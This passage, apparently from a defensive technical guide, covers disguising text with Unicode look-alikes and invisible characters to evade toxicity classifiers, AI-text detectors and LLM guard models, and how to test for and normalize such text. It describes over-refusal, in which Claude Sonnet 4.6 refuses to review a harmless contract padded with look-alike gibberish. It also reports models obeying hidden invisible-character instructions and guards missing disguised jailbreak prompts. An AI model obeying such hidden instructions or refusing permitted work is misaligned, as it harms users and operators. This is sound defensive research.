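| 0% | 0 | 100% | 0.98 |
| 5% | 15 | 87% | 0.87 |
| 10% | 30 | 68% | 0.68 |
| 15% | 45 | 60% | 0.60 |
| 20% | 60 | 59% | 0.59 |
| 30% | 89 | 59% | 0.58 |

Most of the loss occurs at low replacement rates, probably in part because replacing one letter is enough to keep the classifier from recognizing a word. If replacements fall at random, a five-letter word has a 23% chance of containing at least one at a rate of 5%, a 41% chance at 10% and a 67% chance at 20%. As the rate rises, additional replacements often fall in words that already contain one.

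That can't be the whole explanation, because the chance still rises to 83% at a rate of 30%, while detection stays at 59%. The detector also labelled 76.3% of human-written research abstracts "machine", so it may give some texts that label whatever characters they contain. With a threshold strict enough to clear the human abstracts, it detected only 1.2% of machine-written texts. The 59% is therefore weak evidence that the detector is robust.

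The flat end is not a general rule. In *Attacking Neural Text Detectors*, Wolff and Wolff (2020) tested an earlier RoBERTa detector on 5,000 texts from the language model GPT-2. Its recall was 97.44% on the original texts. Replacing 1.5% of all characters lowered recall to 42% when the replaced letter was p, 20% when it was a and 16% when it was e. Replacing every a and e lowered it to 0.26%. An accented é lowered recall nearly as much as a Cyrillic е, so a test that covers only Cyrillic would miss a serious weakness.

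Detectors also differ in how much they lose. *SilverSpeak* (2024) tested seven, and all fell to about chance level, but at different rates of character replacement. In *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), two detectors missed 97.9% of texts with look-alikes, while the paper's own detector missed 0.6%. An operator therefore can't use another model's curve to predict the loss in their own.

Applying such a curve to toxicity is even riskier, since the two kinds of classifier detect different things. Wolff and Wolff argue that their detector learned what machine-written text is like and labels everything else human. Look-alikes make a text unlike any normal writing, so the detector labels it human. They also used a small version of GPT-2 to rank each word by how likely it was, with higher ranks for less likely words. The average rank was 14 in machine-written text, 128 in human text and 371 in disguised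 machine-written text.

A toxicity classifier has no such reason to treat strange characters as a sign that text is harmless. It may give a disguised insult a low toxicity score because it no longer recognizes it, but it could also learn to associate strange characters with abuse.

Creanga and Dinu tried swapping individual words for alternatives, and in 49 of 50 texts no swap lowered the score enough to be worth making, so their detector seems to rely on the whole text. But an insult often depends on one word, so a single replacement can be enough even though it changes a tiny share of the letters. For toxicity, the share of important words altered is probably a better measure than the share of letters altered.

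### A paired test

To measure the loss for their own classifier, an operator needs to run the same items through it in three forms: the original, an altered copy, and the altered copy after the service's own cleaning step. The difference between the original and altered results is the loss from the disguise, and the difference between the altered and cleaned results is what cleaning recovers. Any remaining loss is a failure of the cleaning step or damage that it caused.

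The harmful items should be a random sample of labelled abuse, including messages that the classifier misses even in plain spelling. If the sample contains only messages it catches, recall starts at 100% and any change to the text can only lower it. Baseline recall can be surprisingly low. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perspective missed 32.8% of harmful texts in a look-alike test, but it had also missed between 6% and 38% of unaltered ones, depending on the category.

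**Harmless items.** The harmless set should match the harmful one in length, topic and, where possible, vocabulary, and go through the same alterations. "Never send anyone your account details" is a better match for a scam message than a comment about the weather. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) reports that inserting zero-width characters made one AI-text detector label 98.5% of human-written texts as AI-generated. Cleaning the texts brought the figure back to 1.0%. A test that altered only machine-written texts would have missed this problem and might even have shown better recall.

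**Alterations.** The characters used in the test should come from the operator's own traffic, and each type of disguise should be tested separately. Accented letters, Cyrillic look-alikes, styled letters and invisible characters need different repairs, so a combined figure isn't very useful. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, detection of texts with look-alikes recovered to between 86% and 104% of its original level after cleaning. In another set of texts, where the disguise also swapped whole words, it recovered to only 16 to 91%. Cleaning can't undo a change of wording, so a test that mixes the two kinds of change understates how well cleaning repairs characters.

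Someone should also read a sample of the altered items, because a classifier's failure to flag a message matters little if people can't make it out.

**Restored copies** must come from the real cleaning step, because pasting the original text back in would only measure the baseline twice. It helps to compare the restored text with the original character by character before looking at any scores. *Attacking Only Half the Data* exactly restored 97% of the documents that contained zero-width characters. When a restored copy doesn't match the original, the leftover characters show what the cleaning step still needs to handle.

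A more complete look-alike table can greatly improve detection, though not for every model. *Semantic Superiority vs. Forensic Efficiency* (2025) tested classifiers for scam emails aimed at businesses. One, which relied on measured features of the email, caught 93.12% of the altered emails with a full table and 50.72% with an empty one. Another, based on word counts, caught about 99% either way, perhaps because the rest of the email contained enough suspicious words, which a short insult would not.

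**Input limits.** Disguised text uses more tokens, and many classifiers read only a fixed number. In *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026), a 512-token limit truncated 5.2% of clean texts, 87.3% of those with look-alikes and 99.4% of those with zero-width spaces. Some of the measured loss may come from text the classifier never received. If the live service has the same limit, the loss is real, but splitting long messages may fix it. The result is wrong if only the test has the limit.

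All three forms should go through the same version of the classifier, with the same threshold and preferably on the same day. Variants of the same message are not independent samples. Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano scored 48,000 variants, but these came from only 24 comments, and a different 24 might have given a different result.

*SinoGlyphBench* (2026), a paired test of moderation in Chinese, resamples whole source items together with all of their variants. It reports changes in misses and in false alarms separately. On one of its measures, the average was 75.7%, and resampling by item gave a 95% interval of 74.0% to 77.4%. Resampling by model gave a wider interval, 71.0% to 81.9%, because there were only 12 models. The item-based interval suits an operator with one classifier, while the model-based interval is a rough guide to how classifiers in general would do.

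### A worked example

Suppose an operator takes 200 harmful and 200 matched harmless messages and puts one Cyrillic look-alike into an important word of each. The classifier gives these invented results:

| | Original | Altered | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages flagged, of 200 | 160 | 90 | 150 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Harmless messages flagged, of 200 | 10 | 30 | 12 |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 15% | 6% |

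The disguise lowers recall by 35 percentage points. Cleaning recovers 60 of the 70 lost detections, or 86%, and removes most of the additional false alarms. The remaining differences are few enough for the operator to review by hand.

The paired results also show how many detections changed in each direction. Suppose the classifier missed 80 of the 160 messages it had caught in plain spelling but caught 10 of the 40 it had missed. The net loss is still 70 messages, or 35 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 27 to 43 points. The 10 new detections are odd because the disguise added no evidence of abuse. Together with the 20 additional false alarms, they suggest that the classifier treats Cyrillic letters themselves as a sign of abuse, which would make false alarms more likely for people who write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets.

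Suppose the operator repeats the test with invisible characters and recall stays at 0.80. The average recall over the two disguises is then 0.625, which doesn't match the recall for either one. This average would also change if the operator ran more tests of one kind than the other.

To estimate the effect on the whole service, the operator needs to know how common disguise is. If 10% of harmful messages contain a Cyrillic look-alike and the rest are in plain spelling, overall recall without cleaning is

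0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.765

The disguise then lowers the service's overall recall by only 3.5 points, because few harmful messages use it today. Recall on disguised messages is 35 points lower, which is what any sender can gain by starting to use the disguise. If half of all harmful messages used it, overall recall would drop to 0.625.

### Why synthetic tests and real traffic disagree

A synthetic test usually disguises every message, so treating the larger number as the loss in live traffic overstates that loss. Randomly chosen characters can increase the overstatement, as they did with the blackmail emails. Searching for the most damaging change, as "Bad Characters" does, increases it even more. Such a search is a fair test of what a patient attacker could do, but most people who post disguised insults probably don't test hundreds of versions first.

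Tests also tend to evaluate the classifier on its own. *Attacking Only Half the Data* argues that results on uncleaned text measure whether anyone processed the text, not how good the detector is. A large loss on raw text with zero-width characters is irrelevant to a service that already removes them. It is also less relevant to services that check senders and links as well as text.

Other features of a synthetic test make the loss look too small. Random replacement often misses the one word that matters, whereas someone trying to get an insult past a filter will alter the insult. Tests that make one replacement per message also understate the loss when senders convert the whole text, as many in the Twitter data do. Finally, test sets often consist of blatant abuse that scores close to 1, so the scores can fall a good deal and still be above the threshold. If the threshold is 0.80, a milder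 insult that scores 0.82 will pass the filter once its score falls by more than 0.02.

The mistake that most inflates results is using the same look-alike table to create the disguises and to undo them. Restoration will then be nearly perfect, no matter which look-alikes the table omits. A better test uses disguises from recent messages that nobody used to build the table. The operator has to update this set periodically because new look-alikes keep appearing.

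Real disguised messages avoid most of these problems. Cooper and colleagues used them in a paired test, comparing tweets as posted with restored versions. Such samples are biased, because an operator can only restore messages that someone has found, and the best disguises may be missing. Harmless examples are also scarce, since people rarely disguise innocent messages. Ordinary messages in Russian or Greek, names with accents, and emoji with joiners can fill part of that gap. A synthetic set is still useful for characters that have not yet appeared in the traffic, as long as the operator reports its results separately.

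## Testing language models and the guard models in front of them

When a toxicity classifier misses a disguised insult, the harm comes from people reading it. With a chatbot, the main danger is that the guard model misses a disguised harmful request and the larger model behind it understands and answers it. Testing either model alone doesn't show how often this happens.

An operator needs to know whether the guard model fails to flag a disguised request, whether the language model can interpret it, and whether the language model complies with it.

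### Multiplying the three chances

The chance that a disguised harmful request gets a harmful answer is

P(harmful answer) = P(guard misses) × P(model understands | guard misses) × P(model complies | guard misses and model understands)

The vertical bar means "given that". The formula assumes that a model can't give a harmful answer to a request it hasn't understood, which should nearly always be true. If the service also checks replies, the result has to be multiplied by the chance that this check misses the harmful answer.

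Suppose senders submit 1,000 disguised harmful requests. The guard misses 400, the model understands 360 of those, and it complies with 36. These numbers are invented, as are the changes in the table:

| Change | Guard misses | Model understands | Model complies | Harmful answers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 36 |
| no guard | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 90 |
| guard misses half as many | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 18 |
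| model complies half as often | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 18 |
| both improvements | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 9 |

Halving any of the three chances halves the number of harmful answers, but equal reductions in percentage points have different effects. Lowering the guard's miss rate by 5 points, from 0.40 to 0.35, prevents 4 or 5 harmful answers, while lowering compliance by 5 points prevents 18. The last few points are usually the hardest to gain, however. Making the model worse at reading would also lower the total, but it would hurt honest users who make typing errors or mix alphabets.

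An operator should measure how often the model understands disguised requests using only the requests that the guard missed, because the same disguise affects both the guard and the model. Suppose half of the requests have a light disguise, which the guard misses 20% of the time and the model always understands. The other half have a heavy disguise, which the guard misses 60% of the time and the model understands only 20% of the time. Of every 100 requests, 10 lightly disguised ones and 6 heavily disguised ones both pass the guard and make sense to the model, for a total of 16%. Multiplying the guard's average miss rate (40%) by the model's average rate of understanding (60%) would give 24%, which is too high.

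### Whether the guard misses the request

Hackett, Birch and colleagues tested six guards in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (2025). Several missed many altered prompts, though a newer version of one missed about 20%, compared with 77% for its predecessor. *Baszta* (2026), a safety classifier for Polish, also has trouble with disguised text. Most of its remaining errors on a hate-speech test involved altered spellings, including look-alike characters.

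Using a large language model as the guard instead doesn't remove the problem. *SinoGlyphBench* tested 12 such models on labelling Chinese messages as hostile, abusive, benign or dependent on context. The disguises either split characters into their visible parts or replaced those parts with look-alikes from other scripts. Two people who saw the altered characters without context identified 99% of them, so the messages were still readable.

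The disguise raised the share of harmful messages that the models missed by 6.1 percentage points and the share of other messages that they flagged by 4.7 points. The models differed widely. The next table gives the percentage of correct decisions that stayed correct when the disguise covered as much of the message as possible:

| Model | Characters split into parts | Parts replaced with look-alikes |
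|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 98 | 92 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 88 | 77 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83 | 67 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71 | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63 | 63 |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 52 | 43 |

Each figure is based on only about 90 to 110 messages, so small differences mean little. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. Model size doesn't explain it, since Intern-S1-Pro has a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

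In the same test, disguising only the words that determined the label left 77% of correct decisions unchanged, and disguising only the other words left 82% unchanged. Losing nearly a fifth of correct decisions to changes in unimportant words suggests that many of these decisions were unreliable to begin with. Even on the original text, the models matched the human labels for only 51% of hostile messages and 30% of abusive ones. An operator who wants to use a general language model as a guard should check how well it applies the service's rules to ordinary text before worrying about disguised text.

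### Whether the model understands the request

Language models can read heavily altered prose if the context makes the words easy to guess. In *The new DDoS*, the developer paultendo gave GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 contracts and medical instructions containing look-alikes. In one contract, the altered words included "not" and "without", so skipping one would have reversed the meaning of a clause. Both models interpreted all 70 of these words correctly over five runs. They also read every clause correctly in a version with 57% of the lowercase letters replaced, although it used about five times as many tokens as the original.

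The test used only a few documents, and the developer had set the models to answer as consistently as possible, so repeated runs add little evidence. The sentences were also predictable. For example, "Shall ___ be limited to the total fees paid" makes sense in a contract only with "not" in the gap.

*Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (Alexander, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) examines the effect of altering unpredictable characters in exam problems. The team wanted to stop students from pasting homework into chatbots, but their look-alikes hardly worked at first. ChatGPT and Gemini solved a well-known problem about irrational numbers even after the team had altered nearly every character, which made the problem hard for people to read.

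The models seem to have relied on familiar versions of the problems instead of the text they were given. When the researchers deleted the word "rational" from "nonzero rational number", the models restored it without comment and proved the textbook version. So the researchers changed a detail in the problems where necessary, then disguised the new detail. In a puzzle about an 8-gallon jug, they replaced the 8 with a character that looks like 6. A student would read "6-gallon", but Gemini solved the puzzle for 8 gallons.

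In this way the team got wrong answers to all 69 of its text-only questions from both ChatGPT and Gemini. On average it took 1.5 attempts for ChatGPT and 1.7 for Gemini, with about three altered characters per attempt. These figures overstate how often a look-alike would confuse a model by accident, because the team chose characters the models didn't recognize and kept trying until the model answered wrongly. The smallest number of altered characters was zero, which suggests the models got at least one question wrong in its original form. The team didn't report which versions of ChatGPT and Gemini it used.

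The two results are consistent because a model can restore a common word from its surroundings but may replace a number, a name or an unusual term with something more familiar. The model can often understand the outline of a disguised harmful request, so an operator shouldn't assume that it can't read one. It may still get a detail wrong and answer a slightly different request.

**Invisible text.** In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) tested instructions written entirely in invisible characters. A person can't see any of such an instruction, but can still read a visible word that has invisible characters inside it. Each of 30 trivia questions contained a hidden instruction to reply with a particular wrong answer. Graves counted a reply as following the instruction only if it gave the hidden answer and not the correct one.

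The test used five models and two ways of encoding the hidden text. In some runs the models got no hint. In others they learned that certain characters contained an instruction, or received the full decoding rules. Graves ran everything with and without a tool for running Python code, for a total of 8,308 replies. This table combines all the hint levels:

| Model | Followed the hidden instruction without the tool | With the tool |
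|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

With the tool, a model can write a short program to convert the invisible characters into letters, which is much easier than recognizing them directly. But it usually also needs a hint that there is something to decode. Without hints, the models followed at most 1.1% of the hidden instructions when they had no tool and 0 to 11% when they had one. With both the tool and hints, compliance reached 98 to 100% in the most susceptible combinations.

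The high figures therefore measure what a model can decode when someone explains how, and the low ones measure what it does without that help. Text written entirely in invisible characters is a small risk for a chatbot that can't run code. An agent that runs code and reads other people's documents is more exposed, particularly if an outsider could supply its instructions or tool descriptions. Testing one encoding isn't enough, because GPT-5.2 followed almost no instructions in one of the two encodings and about a fifth in the other.

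How well a model detects disguised text also depends on its task. GPT-5.2 never mentioned the strange characters when paultendo asked it to review an altered contract, but it found every substitution when asked whether anyone had manipulated the document. A reply that doesn't mention such characters therefore doesn't mean the text was clean. Sonnet 4.6 pointed out the problem in four of five ordinary reviews.

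### Whether the model complies

Public results on compliance rarely isolate the effect of look-alikes. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026), in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, found that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro held up best against disguised wording. The models' severity-weighted failure score was 13% for disguised wording, compared with 72 to 79% for prompts aimed at weaknesses in how models check their answers. The disguised wording didn't include Unicode look-alikes. A low score could also mean that a model didn't understand some of the requests.

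Developers test their models against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusal training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of Astra, released in September 2026, without the additional classifiers that protect it in normal use, so the results measure the model alone. According to OpenAI, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in one set of cybersecurity tests, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

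The share of requests that the model didn't refuse fell from 41% to 8.5%. Part of that difference may come from the choice of prompts, because OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreak tests used prompts written to defeat earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly. Memorization probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, since half of the fixed prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, and Astra still refused at a high rate.

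OpenAI also tested attackers who could adjust their approach after each reply, and used a much stricter standard: the model succeeded only if it gave no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts. In the invented example above, a single disguised request had a 3.6% chance of getting a harmful answer. If attempts were independent, a sender who made ten would have a 31% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, so the actual chance could be lower, because a disguise that fails once will often fail again, or higher, if the sender learns from each failure. Limiting repeated attempts by one account is worth considering even if the guard and the model both perform well.

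Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1. It set the model's cybersecurity classifiers cautiously and expected them to block some harmless requests. The closely related Claude Mythos 5.1 had mixed results compared with Mythos 5 on Anthropic's standard safety tests.

None of these figures can be used directly in the formula as the chance of compliance. A test that removes the guard but doesn't check whether the model understood the prompt measures understanding and compliance together. The prompts also use many kinds of tricks, so a model that refuses 91.5% of them may refuse more or less often when requests are written with look-alike characters.

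Reverse CAPTCHA gives some evidence on whether models follow a hidden instruction once they can decode it. In some runs, the instruction began with an order to ignore everything earlier, which makes it look like an attack. Claude Opus 4 followed 23.9% of these instructions and 32.0% of the politely worded ones, while GPT-5.2 followed 6.1% and 11.8%. Sonnet 4 followed more of the attack-like instructions (59.6%) than the polite ones (43.7%). However, the polite figures seem to include runs with few or no decoding hints, while every attack run included full decoding rules. Better hints could explain Sonnet 4's higher rate on the attack runs, but not the lower rates for the other two models, which probably have some training against this kind of attack.

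### Why a disguised request gets through

One explanation for a harmful answer is that the model's refusal training used mostly ordinary spelling. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) calls this problem "mismatched generalization". A model learns to read and reason from an enormous range of text, but safety training uses much less, so the model may fail to apply it to unfamiliar forms. The other explanation is that the disguise removes too much meaning for the model or guard to recognize the request.

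Loss of meaning can't easily explain a useful answer to a harmful request, since the model must have understood what the sender wanted. It is a better explanation for a guard's miss or an irrelevant reply. An operator can test for both:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The model restates the disguised request correctly and also answers it | gap in refusal training |
| The model restates it wrongly or answers a different question | loss of meaning |
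| The model refuses harmless requests in the same disguise | reaction to the strange characters |
| Cleaning the text restores the refusal | either a training gap or loss of meaning |

Cleaning the text works well as a fix but reveals little about the cause of the failure, because it restores both the model's ability to read the text and its ability to recognize it from safety training.

Enciphered text, which is harder to read than look-alikes, provides the clearest evidence for a training gap. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) found that models able to decipher such text could still give unsafe answers or refuse too much. These models had the necessary information, so their safety training must have failed to handle it properly.

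*TrajGuard* (2026) supports the same explanation. It reports that Llama Guard 3, which reads only text, did badly on enciphered prompts. The paper's own detector monitors the large model's internal state while the model writes its answer. Across four models and a range of attacks, it stopped 95% of attacks on average, usually within the first 18 to 33 tokens of the answer. If enciphered requests had lost their meaning, the detector would have had little to find in that internal state. The guard missed requests that the larger model could interpret, and operators should worry about that mismatch.

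Training also seems to matter for the guards. The two versions that Hackett and colleagues compared started from the same base model, so model size can't explain the newer one's improvement. The altered text must still have contained enough information for a classifier of that size to recognize most of the prompts. *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Model* (2025) similarly found that robustness varied widely among older open models and did not rise steadily with size.

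Models can also lose the meaning of the text, as the exam problems showed. A model that reads 6 gallons as 8 has lost information that refusal training would not restore. *SinoGlyphBench* tried to measure both kinds of failure by asking each model to copy the visible text, recover the intended message and then judge it. The copy was wrong in 25% of the disguised cases, and in another 12% the copy was acceptable but the recovered message was not. In 33%, the model recovered the message but still chose the wrong label.

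That last figure is weaker evidence of a problem with safety judgments than it appears, because the models often chose the wrong label for undisguised messages too. The split also depends on how closely the copy and the recovered message have to match the originals. With stricter limits, copying errors rose to 34% and judgment errors fell to 27%. The results show that both kinds of failure occur, but the exact shares are unreliable.

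When a recent model gives a harmful answer to common words in ordinary sentences, the more likely explanation is a gap in training. For numbers, names and rare terms, there is a serious possibility that the model didn't understand the text. Further refusal training on disguised text should help if the model understands the request, but otherwise it might only teach the model to refuse anything with strange characters.

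### What counts as a refusal

A model that can't interpret a request often produces gibberish, repeats the request or answers something else. None of this is harmful, so a simple test may count these outputs as refusals and rate the model as safer when it understands less.

*Safety for Whom?* (2026), a test of assistants that handle speech and images, avoids this by recording understanding and refusal separately. Its four outcomes work equally well for disguised text:

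| | Refused | Not refused |
|---|---|---|
| **Understood** | the model recognized the harm | the model complied |
| **Not understood** | the model refused for some other reason | the reply was irrelevant or unusable |

Only the top left outcome is evidence that the safety training worked, and the others are common. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) examined 200 non-harmful answers in Chinese and Hindi from four fairly small models. Only 40% were real refusals. In 51.5%, the model either declined because of the language or failed to produce a usable answer. Among larger models, real refusals made up 70 to 91% of non-harmful answers. The study used translation rather than disguised characters, but in both cases counting every non-harmful answer as a refusal overstates the effect of safety training.

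AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, records that LFM2-24B-A2B, a small open model, passed all 256 tests with text hidden in invisible characters. The model did not output the decoded text, but the score doesn't show whether it recognized an attack or simply couldn't decode the characters. If it couldn't decode them, an operator who replaced it with a more capable model might lose that protection without noticing.

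Suppose a model receives 1,000 disguised requests. It understands 400, of which it refuses 300 and answers 100, and it gives unusable replies to the other 600. If the unusable replies count as refusals, the refusal rate is 90%, but among the requests the model understood, it is 75%. A newer model that understood all 1,000 requests and refused at the same 75% rate would give 250 harmful answers, compared with the old model's 100.

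*Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) has a sensible rule for labelling replies. A reply that gives usable harmful help counts as harmful help, even if it includes a warning. Otherwise, a clear refusal or a safe redirection counts as a refusal. Repetitive and uncertain replies count as neither but stay in the total, so the rates of refusal and harmful help may not add up to 100%. The remainder is the share of replies that the test couldn't classify as either.

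Automatic graders need checking too. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) describes errors in its own tests of encoded prompts. One grader counted a repeated request as a refusal. Another required almost exact decoding, so it marked models as failing to understand text they had decoded nearly word for word. A third was meant to detect successful jailbreaks but counted any reply that wasn't a refusal, so it reported jailbreaks in 61 to 70% of replies to plainly spelled harmless prompts. Most of the errors the paper lists made models look safer than they were, and people are unlikely to look for mistakes in a good result.

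A test of refusals therefore also needs disguised harmless requests, as the paired test of a classifier does. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate of 0.99 on encoded harmful prompts could be due to either the harmful content or the encoding, and only harmless prompts could show which. If a model refuses 99% of harmless prompts when they are encoded and 10% in plain text, the encoding is causing the refusals. If it refuses 95% in plain text, the encoding has little effect.

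Look-alikes can also cause this kind of over-refusal. When paultendo surrounded a harmless contract with blocks of look-alike gibberish, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to review it every time, even when the contract itself was spelled normally. This behaviour would get a perfect score on a test with only harmful requests, but in a real service someone could use it to stop the model from processing a document.

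### Why older results don't carry over

The models tested in Reverse CAPTCHA and with the look-alike contracts are older than GPT-6 Astra, and one of the guards that Hackett and colleagues tested dates from 2023. Each of the three chances may have changed since then, and they don't all change in the same direction.

Better models will probably understand more disguised text, which raises the risk, while better refusal training lowers it. In the example with 1,000 requests, the older model complied with 25% of the requests it understood. If the newer model understands all of them, it must comply with fewer than 10% to give fewer harmful answers than the older one. OpenAI's cybersecurity results suggest that a reduction of this size is possible within one model generation, but they don't show that it happened for disguised text.

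Tool use further complicates the comparison, since Reverse CAPTCHA shows that a result from a chatbot without tools is a poor guide to how the same model behaves when running code as an agent. Training against hidden instructions has also improved. In OpenAI's tests of malicious instructions placed in outside content, Astra resisted 99.79%, up from 96.23%, which cut the failure rate to about one-eighteenth. Those tests did not specifically target invisible characters, so they are not a basis for estimating how Astra would do on Reverse CAPTCHA.

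An operator should rerun the tests whenever the guard, the model, its instructions or its tools change. The operator can reuse the same stored messages and add some recent ones. For each message, the operator should record the guard's decision, the model's reply and, from a separate conversation, the model's account of what the message asks for. That account may overstate what the model would detect unprompted, because a direct question leads it to examine the message more closely. The test should therefore send messages to the model even when the guard blocks them. Otherwise the operator can't tell how the model would respond if a small change in the disguise got them past the guard.

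## Normalizing text step by step

A paired test shows how much a cleaning step recovers, but the operator has to build that step first. Most of the work is normalization, which means rewriting text so that different encodings of the same text become one string. A sensible order is:

1. Keep the original message and work on a copy.
2. Apply NFKC, which turns styled letters into ordinary ones.
3. Delete invisible characters.
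4. Fold case, so that capital and small letters match.
5. Replace the look-alikes that remain.
6. Run the filter on the copy.

This approach dates back to at least 2002, when the Network Working Group published a procedure for preparing text such as domain names. The procedure includes one table of characters to delete and another for case folding with NFKC.

Take the word "account" written with a full-width a, a Cyrillic о and a zero-width space just before the о. In this table, [ZWSP] stands for the zero-width space:

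| Step | Text afterwards | Code points afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Original | ａcc[ZWSP]оunt | FF41 0063 0063 200B 043E 0075 006E 0074 |
| Apply NFKC | acc[ZWSP]оunt | 0061 0063 0063 200B 043E 0075 006E 0074 |
| Delete invisible characters | accоunt | 0061 0063 0063 043E 0075 006E 0074 |
| Fold case | accоunt | 0061 0063 0063 043E 0075 006E 0074 |
| Replace look-alikes | account | 0061 0063 0063 006F 0075 006E 0074 |

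Case folding changes nothing here because the word has no capitals. The other three steps each repair one character, so the word matches "account" in a keyword list only after all three.

### Keeping the original

The service should store and deliver the message as the sender wrote it and use the cleaned copy only for filtering. NFKC discards information. For example, it turns 2⁵ into 25, and the result doesn't reveal which of the two the sender typed. Cleaning also removes the evidence that someone disguised a word, which a moderator may want to see. The operator also needs the originals to test whether a revised look-alike table works better than the old one.

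The copy can differ in length from the original, so it helps to record which original character each character of the copy came from. In the example, the о is the fifth character of the original but the fourth of the copy. Without this record, a moderation tool may highlight the wrong part of a message.

### The four normalization forms

Unicode often has more than one way to store the same text. The letter é can be the single character U+00E9, or a plain e followed by a combining accent (U+0301) that appears above it. Unicode calls these two versions canonically equivalent, and they should always look the same. A full-width ａ and a plain a are only compatibility equivalent, a weaker relation in which they are the same letter but may look different.

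*Unicode Normalization Forms* (Whistler, 2026) describes four forms, one for each combination of two choices. All four undo canonical differences, and the two with a K in their names also undo compatibility differences. Forms ending in D (for decomposition) leave letters and accents apart, while those ending in C (for composition) put them back together.

| Form | Undoes compatibility differences | Recombines letters and accents | é | ａ | ẛ |
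|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFD | no | no | 0065 0301 | FF41 | 017F 0307 |
| NFC | no | yes | 00E9 | FF41 | 1E9B |
| NFKD | yes | no | 0065 0301 | 0061 | 0073 0307 |
| NFKC | yes | yes | 00E9 | 0061 | 1E61 |

The last column shows a long s, an old form of the letter s, with a dot above it. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Normalization*, it is one of only three characters that give a different result under each of the four normalization forms.

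To produce NFKC, a program first breaks characters into their components until none can be broken down further. It then sorts any accents that follow a letter into a fixed order, so that typing two accents in either order gives the same string. Finally, it combines letters and accents into single characters where Unicode has them.

The Consortium recommends NFC for general text and NFKC for identifiers such as usernames, especially where security matters. A filter's copy of a message is more like an identifier than general text, since it is used only for comparison. NFKC is therefore a reasonable choice for the copy but a poor one for the message the service delivers. Whistler warns that the two K forms "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". He compares them to converting text to capitals, which helps identify its core meaning but isn't always appropriate.

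### What NFKC changes and what it leaves

| Character | Code point | After NFKC |
|---|---|---|
| full-width a | U+FF41 | a |
| mathematical bold a | U+1D41A | a |
| circled 1 | U+2460 | 1 |
| the ligature ﬁ | U+FB01 | f and i |
| long s | U+017F | s |
| no-break space | U+00A0 | ordinary space |
| Cyrillic а | U+0430 | no change |
| á | U+00E1 | no change |
| zero-width space | U+200B | no change |
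| soft hyphen | U+00AD | no change |
| tag space | U+E0020 | no change |

NFKC converts a mathematical bold a to a plain a because it is a variant of the same letter, but it leaves a Cyrillic а unchanged because that is a different letter with the same shape. NFKC alone would therefore have undone few of the disguises in the offensive tweets, which were mostly Cyrillic, and would have left the tag characters in the loan emails in place.

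Text that contains only ASCII, the basic English character set, doesn't change under any of the four normalization forms, so a program can skip the NFKC step for it. Other text can get longer. The worst case is U+FDFA, a single character for a whole Arabic phrase, which NFKC expands to 18 characters. A service that limits input length should check the length again after normalizing.

Joining two normalized strings doesn't always produce a normalized string, because an accent at the start of the second may combine with a letter at the end of the first. A filter that receives text in pieces, such as a guard model checking a reply while the language model is still writing it, should normalize the joined text rather than each piece separately.

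NFKC is also very stable. Since Unicode 4.1, the Unicode Consortium has guaranteed that a string will normalize to the same result in every version that includes all its characters. The release notes in *Unicode® 18.0.0 (DRAFT)* (2026) list no significant changes to the normalization forms, but the release adds 13,047 characters. A program with older data leaves newer characters unchanged, such as the outlined capital letters added in Unicode 16. An operator should know which Unicode version the filter's programming language or library uses, since it may be several years behind.

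### Invisible characters

The Unicode property Default_Ignorable_Code_Point marks characters that software should normally not display. It covers zero-width spaces, soft hyphens, word joiners, tag characters and the controls that change text direction, so it is a good basis for the list of characters to delete. It doesn't cover older control characters such as the backspace, which need a separate rule.

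The program should delete these characters, not replace them with spaces. A space would turn the example into "acc ount", which still disguises the word. If a sender separates two words with only a zero-width space, deleting it will join them, but they already look joined on the screen.

Some languages and emoji need invisible characters, which is another reason to delete them only in the copy.

Direction controls are harder to handle, because deleting them leaves the text in its stored order. In the example from Boucher and colleagues, the reader would still see account number 1234, but the filter would receive 4321. The program has to put the text into its displayed order before it deletes the controls, or pass the message on for review.

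Deleting a character can also undo the normalization. If a zero-width space separates an e from a combining accent, NFKC can't join them into é, and deleting the space leaves them adjacent but still two characters. Running NFKC again fixes this and takes little computation. Replacing look-alikes can have the same effect, so it's best to do the second run at the end.

### Folding case

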